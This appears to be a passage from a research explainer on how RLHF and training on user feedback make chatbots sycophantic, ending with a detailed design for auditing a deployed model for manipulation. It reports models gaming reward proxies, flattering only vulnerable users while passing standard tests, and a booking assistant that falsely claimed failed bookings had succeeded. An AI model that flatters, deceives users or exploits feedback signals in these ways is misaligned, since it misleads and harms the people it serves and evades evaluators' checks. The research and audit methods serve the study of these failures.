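A newly trained language model can only continue text. To turn it into a chatbot, developers usually train it further on people's preferences, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. The model writes two replies to the same message, and a person chooses the better one.
2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each reply a score. If reply A scores *d* points more than reply B, the predicted probability that people choose A is 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)).
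3. The chatbot writes many more replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty stops the chatbot from moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

No step checks whether a reply is true. Accuracy counts only if the people choosing between replies notice and prefer it, and often they don't. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing preference data that found people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's views.

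Even a slight preference for agreement can have a large effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot goes along with mistaken users 20% of the time and corrects them 80% of the time. When raters compare the two kinds of reply, they choose the agreeable one 55% of the time, so it scores ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.2 points more. If β is the strength of the penalty, full training changes the odds of agreement as follows:

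New odds = old odds × e^(*d*/β)

With β at 0.1, the odds of agreement rise from 0.25 to about 1.86, so the chatbot agrees with mistaken users 65% of the time. Halving the penalty raises this to 93%. The raters were almost evenly split, but training favours the higher-scoring reply even when the difference is small.

By the same arithmetic, optimisation can make a chatbot more honest. If raters had chosen the correction 55% of the time, agreement would have fallen from 20% to about 3%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that earlier work often left it unclear whether the reward, the optimisation or both made models more sycophantic. In this example, the increase in sycophancy requires both a small bias in the scores and enough optimisation to magnify it.

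### Training on users' own reactions

Users have more reason than paid raters to enjoy being told they are right, because they judge replies to their own messages, while paid raters mostly judge replies to someone else. User feedback also attracts companies because it is free.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Meta on the effects of training a chatbot on such feedback. Users of the company's chatbot can put a heart, called a Love reaction, on a reply, and they do so for about one message in 1,000. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these hearts. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight the hearts had relative to the usual scores for helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned users to one of the three.

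| Weight on Love reactions | Love reactions from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes show a model exploiting a proxy metric. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to end conversations. In one case it answered a greeting by telling the user it had been nice chatting. The engineers could easily spot this. They also found that replies had become more cheerful, and it is much harder to say when cheerfulness becomes a fault. Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where an honest reply may be unwelcome. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones.

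The three versions were otherwise trained the same way, so the weight on hearts caused these differences. But the helpfulness scores came from another reward model, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone was worse off.

Another Meta team decided against training its social chatbots directly on thumbs-up reactions. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) explain in *CharacterFlywheel* that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a model trained on those reactions would learn to flatter. The team used the reactions only to help choose training examples.

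They still optimised the chatbots for engagement, and tested each new version in a week-long A/B test (a randomised comparison of two versions). The reward model scored one version's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on conversations from users, but people who used the new version engaged 2.9% less. Because the A/B test measured engagement, which the team wanted to increase, they noticed that the reward model had become a bad guide. If they had wanted to improve users' judgement or well-being, they would have had to measure that too.

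### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in April 2025, when about 500 million people used the service each week. OpenAI explained the failed update twice, briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then at length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The GPT-4o update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

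OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no figures. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, also reports that OpenAI's teams blamed the sycophancy on the weight given to conversations that users had liked. Meta's experiment with hearts makes this explanation plausible. To find out how much the ratings contributed, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without them, and neither of its accounts mentions such a comparison.

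Before the launch, OpenAI checked the update in three main ways:

- **Offline tests**, which put fixed sets of questions to the model, generally looked good. None of the tests required for a launch tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it.
- **A/B tests** gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. These tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies, and patterns of use.
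- **Expert testers** talked to the model at length. Some of them thought that it felt slightly off.

The company therefore had to decide whether to trust the good metrics or a few people's impressions. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report that the company made many versions of the update and A/B tested a handful on users. Four employees said that users preferred the replies of one version, HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH too readily prolonged conversations and validated users in extravagant language.

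Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told the reporters that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the experts had identified the problem and lacked only a measurement of it to weigh against the A/B test results.

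OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users complained at once. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

That previous version, from late March, was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI went back to it to keep that version's improvements in maths, science and coding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. The March version had been in use for about a month, but users protested publicly only after a more obviously sycophantic version replaced it.

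### Why a test of approval missed the problem

The A/B test seems to have correctly measured what it was meant to measure, since the people who got HH liked it and came back more often. Testing HH on more people would only have made OpenAI more confident in that result.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people ask a chatbot whether to put their savings into a new business. An honest version gets a thumbs-up from 60% of its users and a flattering version from 70%. A year later, 10% of the honest version's users and 14% of the flattering version's users have lost their savings. The A/B test misses these losses because it ends after a week and records only the ratings. Flattery raises both approval and losses by convincing people that a bad plan is good. People who are convinced have reason to thank the chatbot, so bad advice gets better ratings when it is more persuasive.

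OpenAI's accounts don't settle why users complained as soon as everyone had the update. Perhaps most people liked it, and the average was accurate but hid a vocal minority who did not. Or perhaps people enjoyed each compliment until they saw the chatbot praising everyone else too.

The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalised and three who died. These cases can't show what the update did, because it was live for only a few days and there is no control group. But a small A/B test would probably miss harms this rare even if it measured them.

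OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches, and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when the A/B tests look good. Its next default model, GPT-5, validated users less. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by October 2025 the head of ChatGPT was telling staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and that a memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Some users had become attached to GPT-4o. Fortune (2026) describes their protests when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026, although only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it every day.

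### What one agreeable conversation does

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common sycophancy is and how it affects people. They first gave 11 leading models requests for advice, accounts of personal conflicts and descriptions of harmful acts. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

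For general advice, humans affirmed the person's action 39% of the time and the models 48% more, which could mean about 58% (39 × 1.48) or 87% (39 + 48). The paper's charts suggest 87%, because they show each model's difference from the human rate. The rates leave out replies that took no explicit side, and the typical model took a side on only 885 of the 3,027 requests.

For the conflicts, the researchers used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. This set the human rate of siding with the poster at 0%, so anyone who sometimes disagreed with the forum would have scored higher. But the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases, more often than occasional disagreement would explain.

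Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested how sycophantic replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table shows how much higher or lower people rated each outcome after sycophantic replies than after critical ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

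| Outcome | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Wish to use the source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, and often described it as objective or fair. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had read sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had, but this made no significant difference to how much the flattery swayed them.

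These results reproduce OpenAI's problem under controlled conditions. A company that compared the two chatbots on perceived quality, trust and intention to return would have picked the one that left people less willing to apologise.

The experiments provide less evidence about lasting harm. Each person had a single conversation or read a single reply, and the main outcomes were stated intentions, so nobody knows how many later apologised. The effect on willingness to repair was also less than half as large for real conflicts as for imagined ones. Becoming more convinced that you were right is harmful only if you were wrong. In the imagined conflicts, the consensus was that the participant was at fault. But for the live chat, the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, an earlier version of the paper), so some participants may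 well have been in the right.

The control chatbot criticised people, so part of the difference could come from criticism making them humbler rather than from flattery making them surer they were right. Cheng and colleagues had considered a neutral version but found that people often read neutral replies as approval.

### Three weeks of agreement

Later studies by some of the same researchers addressed both the short exposure and the missing neutral comparison. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. For the neutral chatbot, a second model removed approving language from each reply, much as a browser extension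 could on a commercial chatbot.

People who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group, rating them 5.51 instead of 5.70 out of 7 (0.20 SD, p = 0.022). They also became almost as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family. The gap between these two inclinations was 0.19 SD smaller than in the neutral group (p = 0.034).

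The sycophantic chatbot had no significant effect on most other outcomes, including time spent with other people, well-being, how well people felt others understood them, and intellectual humility (readiness to accept that one may be wrong). Only one of the trial's four main outcomes, the preference for advice from the chatbot, changed significantly. Satisfaction with social life was an exploratory measure. As in the trial by MIT and OpenAI, effects smaller than about 0.15 SD remain possible.

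People felt better after the sycophantic conversations and found them more helpful. In a separate single-conversation study, participants felt that the sycophantic chatbot gave them more emotional support than the neutral one, but no more useful information. The better mood after each conversation didn't lead to greater well-being over the three weeks, though one could reasonably argue that making people feel understood is still worth something. People also said they were more likely to act on the sycophantic chatbot's advice, which the researchers judged to be more self-centred.

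Ibrahim and colleagues also tested, with 1,099 people, whether one conversation about a conflict made people blame the other person more or consider that person's point of view less. The sycophantic chatbot did neither, compared with the neutral one. The study asked different questions from Cheng and colleagues', so this is not a failed replication. The result suggests that the large effects Cheng and colleagues found partly reflect the contrast with a critical chatbot, and that flattery does less harm relative to a reply that takes no side.

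Letting users choose may not solve the problem. When 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

### Flattering only the people who reward it

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in simulation that training on user feedback can produce a chatbot that behaves badly with only a few people, which is harder to notice than one that flatters everyone. They trained small open models, mainly one with 8 billion parameters, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models.

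In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again. Most users approved of sensible advice, but some approved of encouragement. Even when only 2% of users preferred encouragement, the model learned to identify them from their descriptions and encourage them, while still giving everyone else good advice.

The reward explains why. Suppose that 98% of users approve of sensible advice 80% of the time and of encouragement 10% of the time, while the other 2% approve of sensible advice 30% of the time and of encouragement 90% of the time.

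| What the chatbot does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sensible advice | 79.0% |
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Encourages only the 2% | 80.2% |

Targeting earns the most approval, so it would win an A/B test, by 1.2 percentage points in this example. Even a test that measured wellbeing directly could miss the harm. If the chatbot made each targeted person worse off by one standard deviation, the average effect across all users would be 0.02 SD, which is smaller than even the 2020 Facebook deactivation experiment could reliably detect.

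Standard tests also failed to detect the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through existing tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and the model that targeted 2% of users scored no worse than before training. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the scores but did little to reduce the behaviour.

Another safeguard used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in one setting it led to a subtler problem. A booking assistant had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error and gave it good ratings. With the filter, it stopped lying and instead talked people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

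These results show what the training can produce, but they don't measure how often it does so. The simulated users were crude, and the descriptions of the vulnerable ones implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, though the targeting still appeared when the researchers left out these hints. Models have become far more capable since 2024, which could make them better at recognising vulnerable people but also easier to train to refuse.

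Later work with real users supports parts of this account. Meta's experiment confirmed that training on reactions makes a model exploit whatever earns them, and that the change is greatest in emotional conversations. But Han and colleagues broke down their results by type of conversation, not person, so they can't show whether the model treated vulnerable users differently. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that people with weaker social ties or more trust in AI were more affected, but they had told their chatbot to flatter everyone, so their study couldn't test whether it would target particular users. Researchers are still working on how to measure such targeting, as in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026).

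Williams and colleagues did not test their method on real people because it would have been expensive and possibly unethical. To detect targeting, they suggest checking a model's replies to the kinds of conversation it was trained on, since other test questions may lack the cues that trigger the behaviour. Normally, only the developer has access to those conversations.

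## Designing a study to detect manipulation by a deployed model

An auditor can find flattery by reading a chatbot's replies, but needs an experiment to measure its effect on users. Suppose a company has trained an update to its chatbot partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, and an auditor suspects that the update makes people more dependent on the chatbot and more certain of mistaken beliefs. The company's A/B test found that users liked the update, but OpenAI's test found the same for a GPT-4o update that OpenAI later withdrew. Assume for now that the company will assign users to versions at random and let the auditor survey them.

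### What to compare the update with

The auditor has four possible comparison groups, and the choice determines what the study can find.

| What the comparison group gets | What the difference measures | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | The effect of having the updated chatbot at all, including its useful help | Whether the update made the chatbot worse |
| The older version | The effect of everything that changed in the update | Which change was responsible |
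| The same update, trained without the ratings | The effect of training on ratings | Whether either version is better than no chatbot |
| The update's replies with the flattery edited out | The effect of the flattery | Where the flattery came from |

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter. In the experiment, 1,500 people faced decisions such as how to invest money or how much of it to give away. They stated which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one, or none. Even the ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that didn't. Yet compared with no chatbot, it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 SD closer together, probably because it also gave them useful information.

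The more sycophantic chatbot had less of this moderating effect. An auditor who compared it with no chatbot would have found no significant sign that it made people's choices more extreme, but comparing it with the ordinary chatbot would have shown that the extra sycophancy pushed choices in that direction. Running the comparison is better than relying on intuition, since 82% of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had wrongly expected the ordinary chatbot to drive choices apart.

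In the example, the auditor suspects the update, so the older version is the natural main comparison. If the update is harmful, the auditor can test a version trained without the ratings to see whether they caused the harm. To make that version, the company would have to repeat only the last stage of training. But two models trained in the same way can differ by chance, so ideally the company would train several with the ratings and several without.

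Altering the chatbot's behaviour directly is cheaper and lets the auditor test several strengths of the change. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to make its behaviour more or less relationship-seeking. They assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five strengths for four weeks. Attachment peaked at a moderate strength, so a study that tested only the two extremes would have underestimated how attached people can become.

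### Assigning users, not conversations

Companies can randomly assign either users or individual conversations to a version of the model. Assigning conversations gives more data points, but it would hide the harm the auditor is looking for, which builds up over many conversations. If each flattering conversation makes a person slightly more dependent, and half of each person's conversations are flattering, then everyone ends the month equally dependent and the comparison shows no difference. Conlon and Schwardmann could randomise each decision separately because they wanted to know how a chat affected the decision right after it.

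The auditor should assign each account to one version, on every device, for the whole trial. The trial also has to last for weeks. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, relationship-seeking chatbots made people more interested in having an AI companion in future. In a parallel experiment where people had only one conversation, the researchers found no such effect a month later.

### New users, long holdouts and staggered releases

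If everyone already has the update, a test that moves some people back to the older version could miss lasting harm, as the experiment that switched off X's algorithm may have done. The auditor should therefore run a separate test on new users, assigning each to a version at sign-up.

*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) describes a holdout experiment that Twitter began in June 2016, with 1% of accounts in the control group and 4% in the treatment group. Twitter assigned existing accounts at the start and new accounts when people created them, and each account kept its assignment for life. People who switched the algorithm off still counted as treated. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), the experiment showed that the algorithm favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones. Surveys of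 both groups could have shown how years of exposure to the algorithm affected people.

Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms keep holdout groups to measure the cumulative impact of many experiments. If the company keeps improving its chatbot while the holdout stays on the older version, after a year the difference between the groups reflects every update made in that time. To isolate the suspect update, the company would have to freeze both versions. It should still give urgent safety fixes to both groups, and it should record the dates, because the emergency changes during Meta's 2020 election experiments made the results harder to interpret.

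A company that has not yet released the update, and won't withhold it for long, can randomise when people get it. For example, it could give the update to a random tenth of users each week. After five weeks, half the users have it and the other half serve as the control group. Equal steps are simple, but *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023) cites work showing that estimates are more precise if the release starts with a small share, speeds up in the middle and slows down again at the end. A small first group also exposes fewer people if the update is dangerous. But the control group disappears once everyone has the update, so the company can't use a ten-week release to measure harm that takes a year to develop.

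### Nudging people when nobody can assign them

If the company refuses to assign versions, perhaps because users can already choose between them in a menu, the auditor can use an encouragement design, which randomly nudges some people towards one option. Say 2% of users normally switch back to the older version, and a message explaining how raises this to 12%. If the group that got the message ends up 0.006 SD less dependent on average, the effect on those who switched because of it is 0.006 / 0.10 = 0.06 SD.

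*Generalized Encouragement-Based Instrumental Variables for Counterfactual Regression* (2024) sets out the conditions for this calculation. The message must not affect the outcome directly, so it can't warn people about flattery. It also must not make anyone do the opposite of what it encourages. Even then, the result applies only to people whom the message persuades to switch. The auditor is most worried about the users most attached to the update, and they will probably ignore the message.

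Nudges can also help researchers study how people affect each other. *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (2014) describes an experiment for Facebook that hides the comment box under a person's posts from a random share of their friends. Those friends then comment less, so researchers can see whether getting fewer comments makes the person less active.

### Outcomes the company did not train for

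The company trained the update to earn thumbs-up ratings, so the auditor should measure dependence and mistaken certainty directly, some time after the conversations and preferably outside the chat.

People can become more dependent on a chatbot while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues found that people at first rated relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than colder ones on a 100-point scale, but after twenty sessions the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Meanwhile, people became more distressed at parting from their chatbot, and this distress grew faster among users of the relationship-seeking versions. The researchers also measured behaviour by letting people spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to their chatbot. The 44% who did so reported much more distress than the others.

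The auditor could offer to pay people to go without the chatbot for a week and compare how much they ask for. The auditor could also have people write a difficult email without help and have independent judges rate it.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows why a study should measure confidence and accuracy separately. Its 557 participants had to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, with a chatbot supplying further examples. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guessed "increases by two" might get 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule, so it can't show that the guess is wrong. With an ordinary chatbot, 5.9% of people found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who got random sequences of even numbers. The ordinary chatbot still made people more confident.

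Batista and Griffiths prove that examples chosen to fit a person's guess would mislead even someone perfectly rational, if they wrongly assumed the examples were a fair sample. The examples would keep raising the person's confidence in the guess but, on average, bring them no closer to the truth.

An auditor could quiz people on the subjects they discuss with the chatbot and combine accuracy and confidence in one score, as *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) does. A right answer held with 80% confidence scores +80, a wrong one with the same confidence scores −80, and no opinion scores 0. The average score can still hide harm. If half of people's beliefs are right and the update raises confidence in every belief by 10 points, the average stays the same even though people have become surer of their wrong beliefs. The auditor should therefore also give the quiz before the trial and report separately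 what happens to beliefs that were wrong at the start.

The auditor can ask people whether they would make the same choice again, for example three months after they used the chatbot to decide whether to quit a job. Someone the chatbot has convinced may still endorse a bad decision, so before asking, the auditor should show everyone the main arguments on both sides. Bank balances or employment records, obtained with the person's consent, would also be a useful check.

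To test whether a version's effects on users outlast it, the company could end the trial by giving both groups the same version for two weeks, with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations cleared. Any remaining difference between the groups would then come from the users, not the chatbot. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Google researchers Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied lasting changes of this kind in how readily people click on search ads. They think much of their method would work for other long-term changes too.

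Many people may not answer a delayed survey. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI, and only 439 of them (37%) took part again about a year later. If harmed users are less likely to answer, the results will understate the difference between the two groups. The auditor should budget for payments and reminders, and send the surveys by email, since people who have stopped using the chatbot won't see a survey inside it.

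### Predicting a year from a month

Dependence may take a year to develop, but the company will want an answer sooner. A surrogate index predicts a long-term effect from short-term measures, based on how the two were related in older data. For example, if each extra daily conversation in the first month was associated with 0.02 SD more dependence after a year, and the update adds 1.5 conversations a day, the predicted effect is 0.03 SD.

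*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method:

1. The treatment and control groups in the new experiment are comparable, which random assignment ensures.
2. Once the analyst knows the short-term measures, knowing which version a person had adds nothing to the prediction of the long-term outcome.
3. The short-term measures predict the long-term outcome equally well in the older data and in the new experiment.

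Predicting long-term effects from early data can work well for business outcomes. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a prediction from the first month's data was indistinguishable from the actual effect on revenue over 18 months. But the 18-month total includes the first month's revenue. There is no such overlap when a study uses people's enjoyment of a chatbot in the first month to predict their dependence on it a year later.

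In the auditor's example, the second and third assumptions could easily fail. Users of older versions may have been satisfied mainly when the chatbot was useful, so satisfaction predicted good outcomes. Flattery raises satisfaction without being useful, so satisfaction no longer predicts outcomes in the same way. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) adds that an unmeasured trait may affect both the short-term measure and the long-term outcome. For example, lonely people may both chat more and become more dependent.

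Sigerson and colleagues report several failures from industry. When Facebook sent people only the most relevant notifications, time spent fell at first but after a year was higher than in the control group. One workshop participant warned that teams can game the stand-in measure. If activity on day 7 has predicted activity on day 60, a team can send everyone a notification on day 7, and activity that day will no longer be a useful predictor. Companies also tend to stop experiments early when a change is obviously bad, so they have less long-term data on harmful changes than on good ones.

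The workshop's participants found that it is often hard to find a better predictor of a long-term outcome than an early measurement of the same outcome. The auditor could therefore use dependence after one month to predict dependence after a year. Some people in the trial should still stay for the full year, because otherwise nobody can check whether the prediction is accurate.

### How many people the study needs

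With *n* people in each of two equal groups, the standard error of the difference is √(2/*n*) SD. To be significant at the 5% level, an estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of getting such an estimate, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors further out, making 2.80 in total. Solving for *n* gives:

People per group = 2 × 2.80² / effect² ≈ 15.7 / effect²

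*Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) rounds the 15.7 to 16 as a rule of thumb. Because the effect is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

| What the auditor wants to detect | Effect | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| An average effect as large as that of leaving Facebook | 0.06 SD | 4,400 |
| The same, if only 85% use their assigned version | 0.051 SD | 6,000 |
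| A smaller average effect | 0.02 SD | 39,000 |
| Harm of 0.5 SD to 2% of users, testing everyone | 0.01 SD | 157,000 |
| The same harm, testing only those 2% | 0.5 SD | 63 |

The last two rows describe the same harm. A company with a hundred million users could easily run the larger study, but an outside auditor who has to pay participants could not. If the auditor can identify vulnerable users beforehand, 126 participants are enough, although finding them would mean screening about 6,300 users.

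Screening doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a questionnaire flags 10% of users, including all the vulnerable ones. One in five of the flagged users would then suffer the harm, giving an average effect of 0.1 SD. The study would need about 1,600 people per group, and the auditor would have to screen about 31,000 users to find them.

A study that is too small can miss harm, and it overstates the harm it does find. With 1,000 people per group and a true effect of 0.06 SD, the auditor has only a 27% chance of a significant result. An estimate must reach about 0.088 SD to be significant, so any significant estimate of harm will be at least about 46% too high. *Rewarding Noise* (2026) argues that the way companies reward their product teams, as well as a lack of good tools, can lead to small tests. An auditor who relies on a company's own null result should therefore check what size of effect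 the test could have detected.

### Several outcomes and subgroups

The auditor has two main outcomes, dependence and mistaken certainty, and so two chances of a false alarm. Under the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which Ibrahim and colleagues used in their three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots, the smaller of the two p-values must be below 0.025 to count as significant. If it is, the other must be below 0.05.

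To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 SD at the stricter threshold, the study needs about 5,300 people per group instead of 4,400. If 85% of participants comply, it needs about 7,300. If 15% also drop out, the auditor has to recruit about 8,600 per group. Adding ten more main outcomes would raise the number further, so it is better to label those outcomes as exploratory.

Comparing effects between subgroups requires even more people. Suppose new and established users each make up half the sample, and the auditor wants to know whether the update's effects on them differ by 0.06 SD. Testing for that difference requires four times as many people as testing for an average effect of the same size, or about 17,400 each in the treatment and control groups before any corrections.

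The auditor should register the subgroups in advance and define them by traits measured before the trial, such as loneliness. The auditor should not define them by how much people use the chatbot during the trial, because the update may change that.

A model might also pick out vulnerable users by cues that nobody has thought of. To look for this, the auditor can search half of the data for any group that seems to suffer more, write down its definition, and test once whether users who fit that definition also suffer more in the other half. This halves the sample for the final test, but a pattern that arose by chance in the first half will probably not reappear in the second.

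### When the groups influence each other

If the company keeps training its models on users' ratings during the trial and pools the ratings from both groups, users of the update help to train the model that the control group gets. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) found evidence of this problem in a recommender system with millions of users. One remedy is to train each group's model only on that group's data, although each model then learns from less data than it would after a full release. Freezing both versions during the trial avoids the problem.

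People also influence each other directly, for example by passing on a chatbot's advice to their partner. If 10% of participants effectively get the other group's version, the measured difference shrinks to 80% of its true size (0.9 − 0.1), according to a formula in *The power of A/B testing under interference* (2017). The study then needs 1 / 0.8² = 1.56 times as many people.

The auditor could assign whole households or workplaces to one version, but people in the same workplace tend to resemble each other, so each additional colleague adds less information. With 20 people per workplace and 5% of the variation in the outcome lying between workplaces, the study would need 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many people as one that assigned individuals. For a chatbot that people mostly use alone, assigning individuals is probably better.

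### When to stop

The auditor will want to look at the results during the trial in case the update does serious harm, but each look adds another chance of a false alarm. Testing at the ordinary 5% level at ten evenly spaced looks raises the risk of at least one false alarm to about 19%.

*Always Valid Inference* (2015) defines p-values that remain valid however often people check them. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a testing service at Adobe that provides confidence intervals with the same property. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones, so a study that uses them needs more people or more time.

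The stopping rule should let the trial end early for harm but not for good results, because dependence may take time to develop. For example, the auditor could commit to moving everyone to the older version as soon as the interval shows that depression is at least 0.1 SD worse with the update.

Statistics are of little help with the rarest and worst outcomes, such as suicide attempts. Even if none of the 8,600 people who start with the update has such a crisis, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 8,600, or around 35,000 people among 100 million users. An independent board should therefore review each case as it happens, with access to the participant's conversations if they have agreed.

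Some ethics boards may object to giving anyone a version the auditor suspects of harm. The objection is weaker when the company has already released the update to everyone, because the trial then protects half of its participants from it. Researchers can first test an unreleased update on simulated users played by other language models. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues point out in *Long-term Measurements* (2026) that this exposes nobody to harm, but that simulated users become unrealistic over long periods and can't reveal risks absent from their training data.

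### Telling manipulation from persuasion

If the trial finds that the update makes people more certain of mistaken beliefs, that would be a harm, but the chatbot may have caused it with honest arguments that happened to be wrong. Counting manipulative phrases in its replies would not be enough to determine whether it had manipulated people.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the US and India, in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro tried to change people's views or choices. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use tactics such as appeals to fear and guilt. In another, they gave it a hidden goal without telling it to use those tactics. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies in the first condition contained at least one such tactic, compared with 8.8% in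 the second. Yet the two conditions were about equally effective at changing people's minds, and both were more effective than a set of written arguments.

Akbulut and colleagues recommend measuring manipulative tactics and their effects separately. Their results also differed between countries and topics, with the largest effects in finance, so a model that passes a test on politics could still manipulate people about money.

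The auditor can run a simple check without any users by asking the updated model about the same mistaken belief twice, once without stating an opinion and once while confidently asserting the belief. If the model corrects the mistake in the first case but agrees with it in the second, missing information alone can't explain the agreement.

A further experiment could test what makes people more certain by editing the replies into four versions, with and without the flattery and the arguments. If people become more certain when only the flattery remains, the chatbot is influencing them without giving them reasons. If the effect depends on the arguments, the auditor has to check whether they are accurate and whether the chatbot left out the other side.

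It also helps to compare participants who were initially right with those who were wrong. Good reasons should make the first group more certain and the second group less certain. If both become more certain by the same amount, the chatbot's influence doesn't depend on whether they were right. Telling some participants that the chatbot tends to agree with its users would test whether its influence is covert. However, open influence can also be manipulative, as with the guilt trips that *Strengthening the EU AI Act* mentions.

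None of these tests shows that anyone intended to manipulate users. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that intent could come from a system's designers, or that foreseeable harm could be enough, as it is in negligence. On that second view, an audit matters because a company that has the results can foresee the harm from keeping the update.

### How a chatbot differs from a feed

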